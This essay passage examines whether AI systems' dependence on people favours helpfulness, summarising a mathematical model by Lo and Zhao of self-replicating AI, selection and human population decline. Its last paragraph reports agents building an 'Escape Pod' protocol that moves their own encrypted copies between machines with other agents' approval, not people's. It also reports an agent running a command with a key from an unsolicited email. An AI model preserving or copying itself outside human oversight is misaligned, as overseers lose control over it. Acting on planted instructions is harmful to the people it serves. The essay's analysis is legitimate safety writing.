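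The novelist Samuel Butler made a similar suggestion in 1863, when he wrote that machines would probably treat us kindly because their existence depended on ours. But an organism can harm what it depends on, as a tapeworm harms its host. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to work out when dependence would favour AI systems that help people.

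In their model, each copy of an AI system either spends some of its resources on helping people or uses them all to make more copies. Helping is a disadvantage in normal times, particularly if rival systems share the benefits of a healthier human population. But copies of the same system can all fail at once, and people may then prefer to restore the systems that helped them. Helping therefore works like insurance, so natural selection can favour a system that does some of it.

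For this to work, people must be good enough at telling which systems helped, and the systems must keep needing people to restore them. Lo and Zhao show that either condition can fail. Systems may learn to restore themselves, or become so numerous that people can restore only a small share of them. People may also stop making the effort to reward helpful systems, because everyone benefits from that effort whether or not they contribute. Even if some helpfulness survives, it may not be enough to keep the human population from declining.

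One of their results partly supports Butler. In the model, AI systems that can't restore themselves at all become more exposed to failures as the human population shrinks, and they never drive people to extinction. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Lo and Zhao haven't tested them on real AI systems. But they show that an AI system can need people's help without having a reason to help people.

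Dependence can also make an agent easier to misuse. One OpenLife agent, liv, accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. The agents have already worked on relying less on any particular machine by creating an "Escape Pod" protocol. It lets an encrypted copy of an agent move to another machine, but only after the group agrees that the agent's host machine has died. An agent that used it would need the approval of other agents rather than of people.
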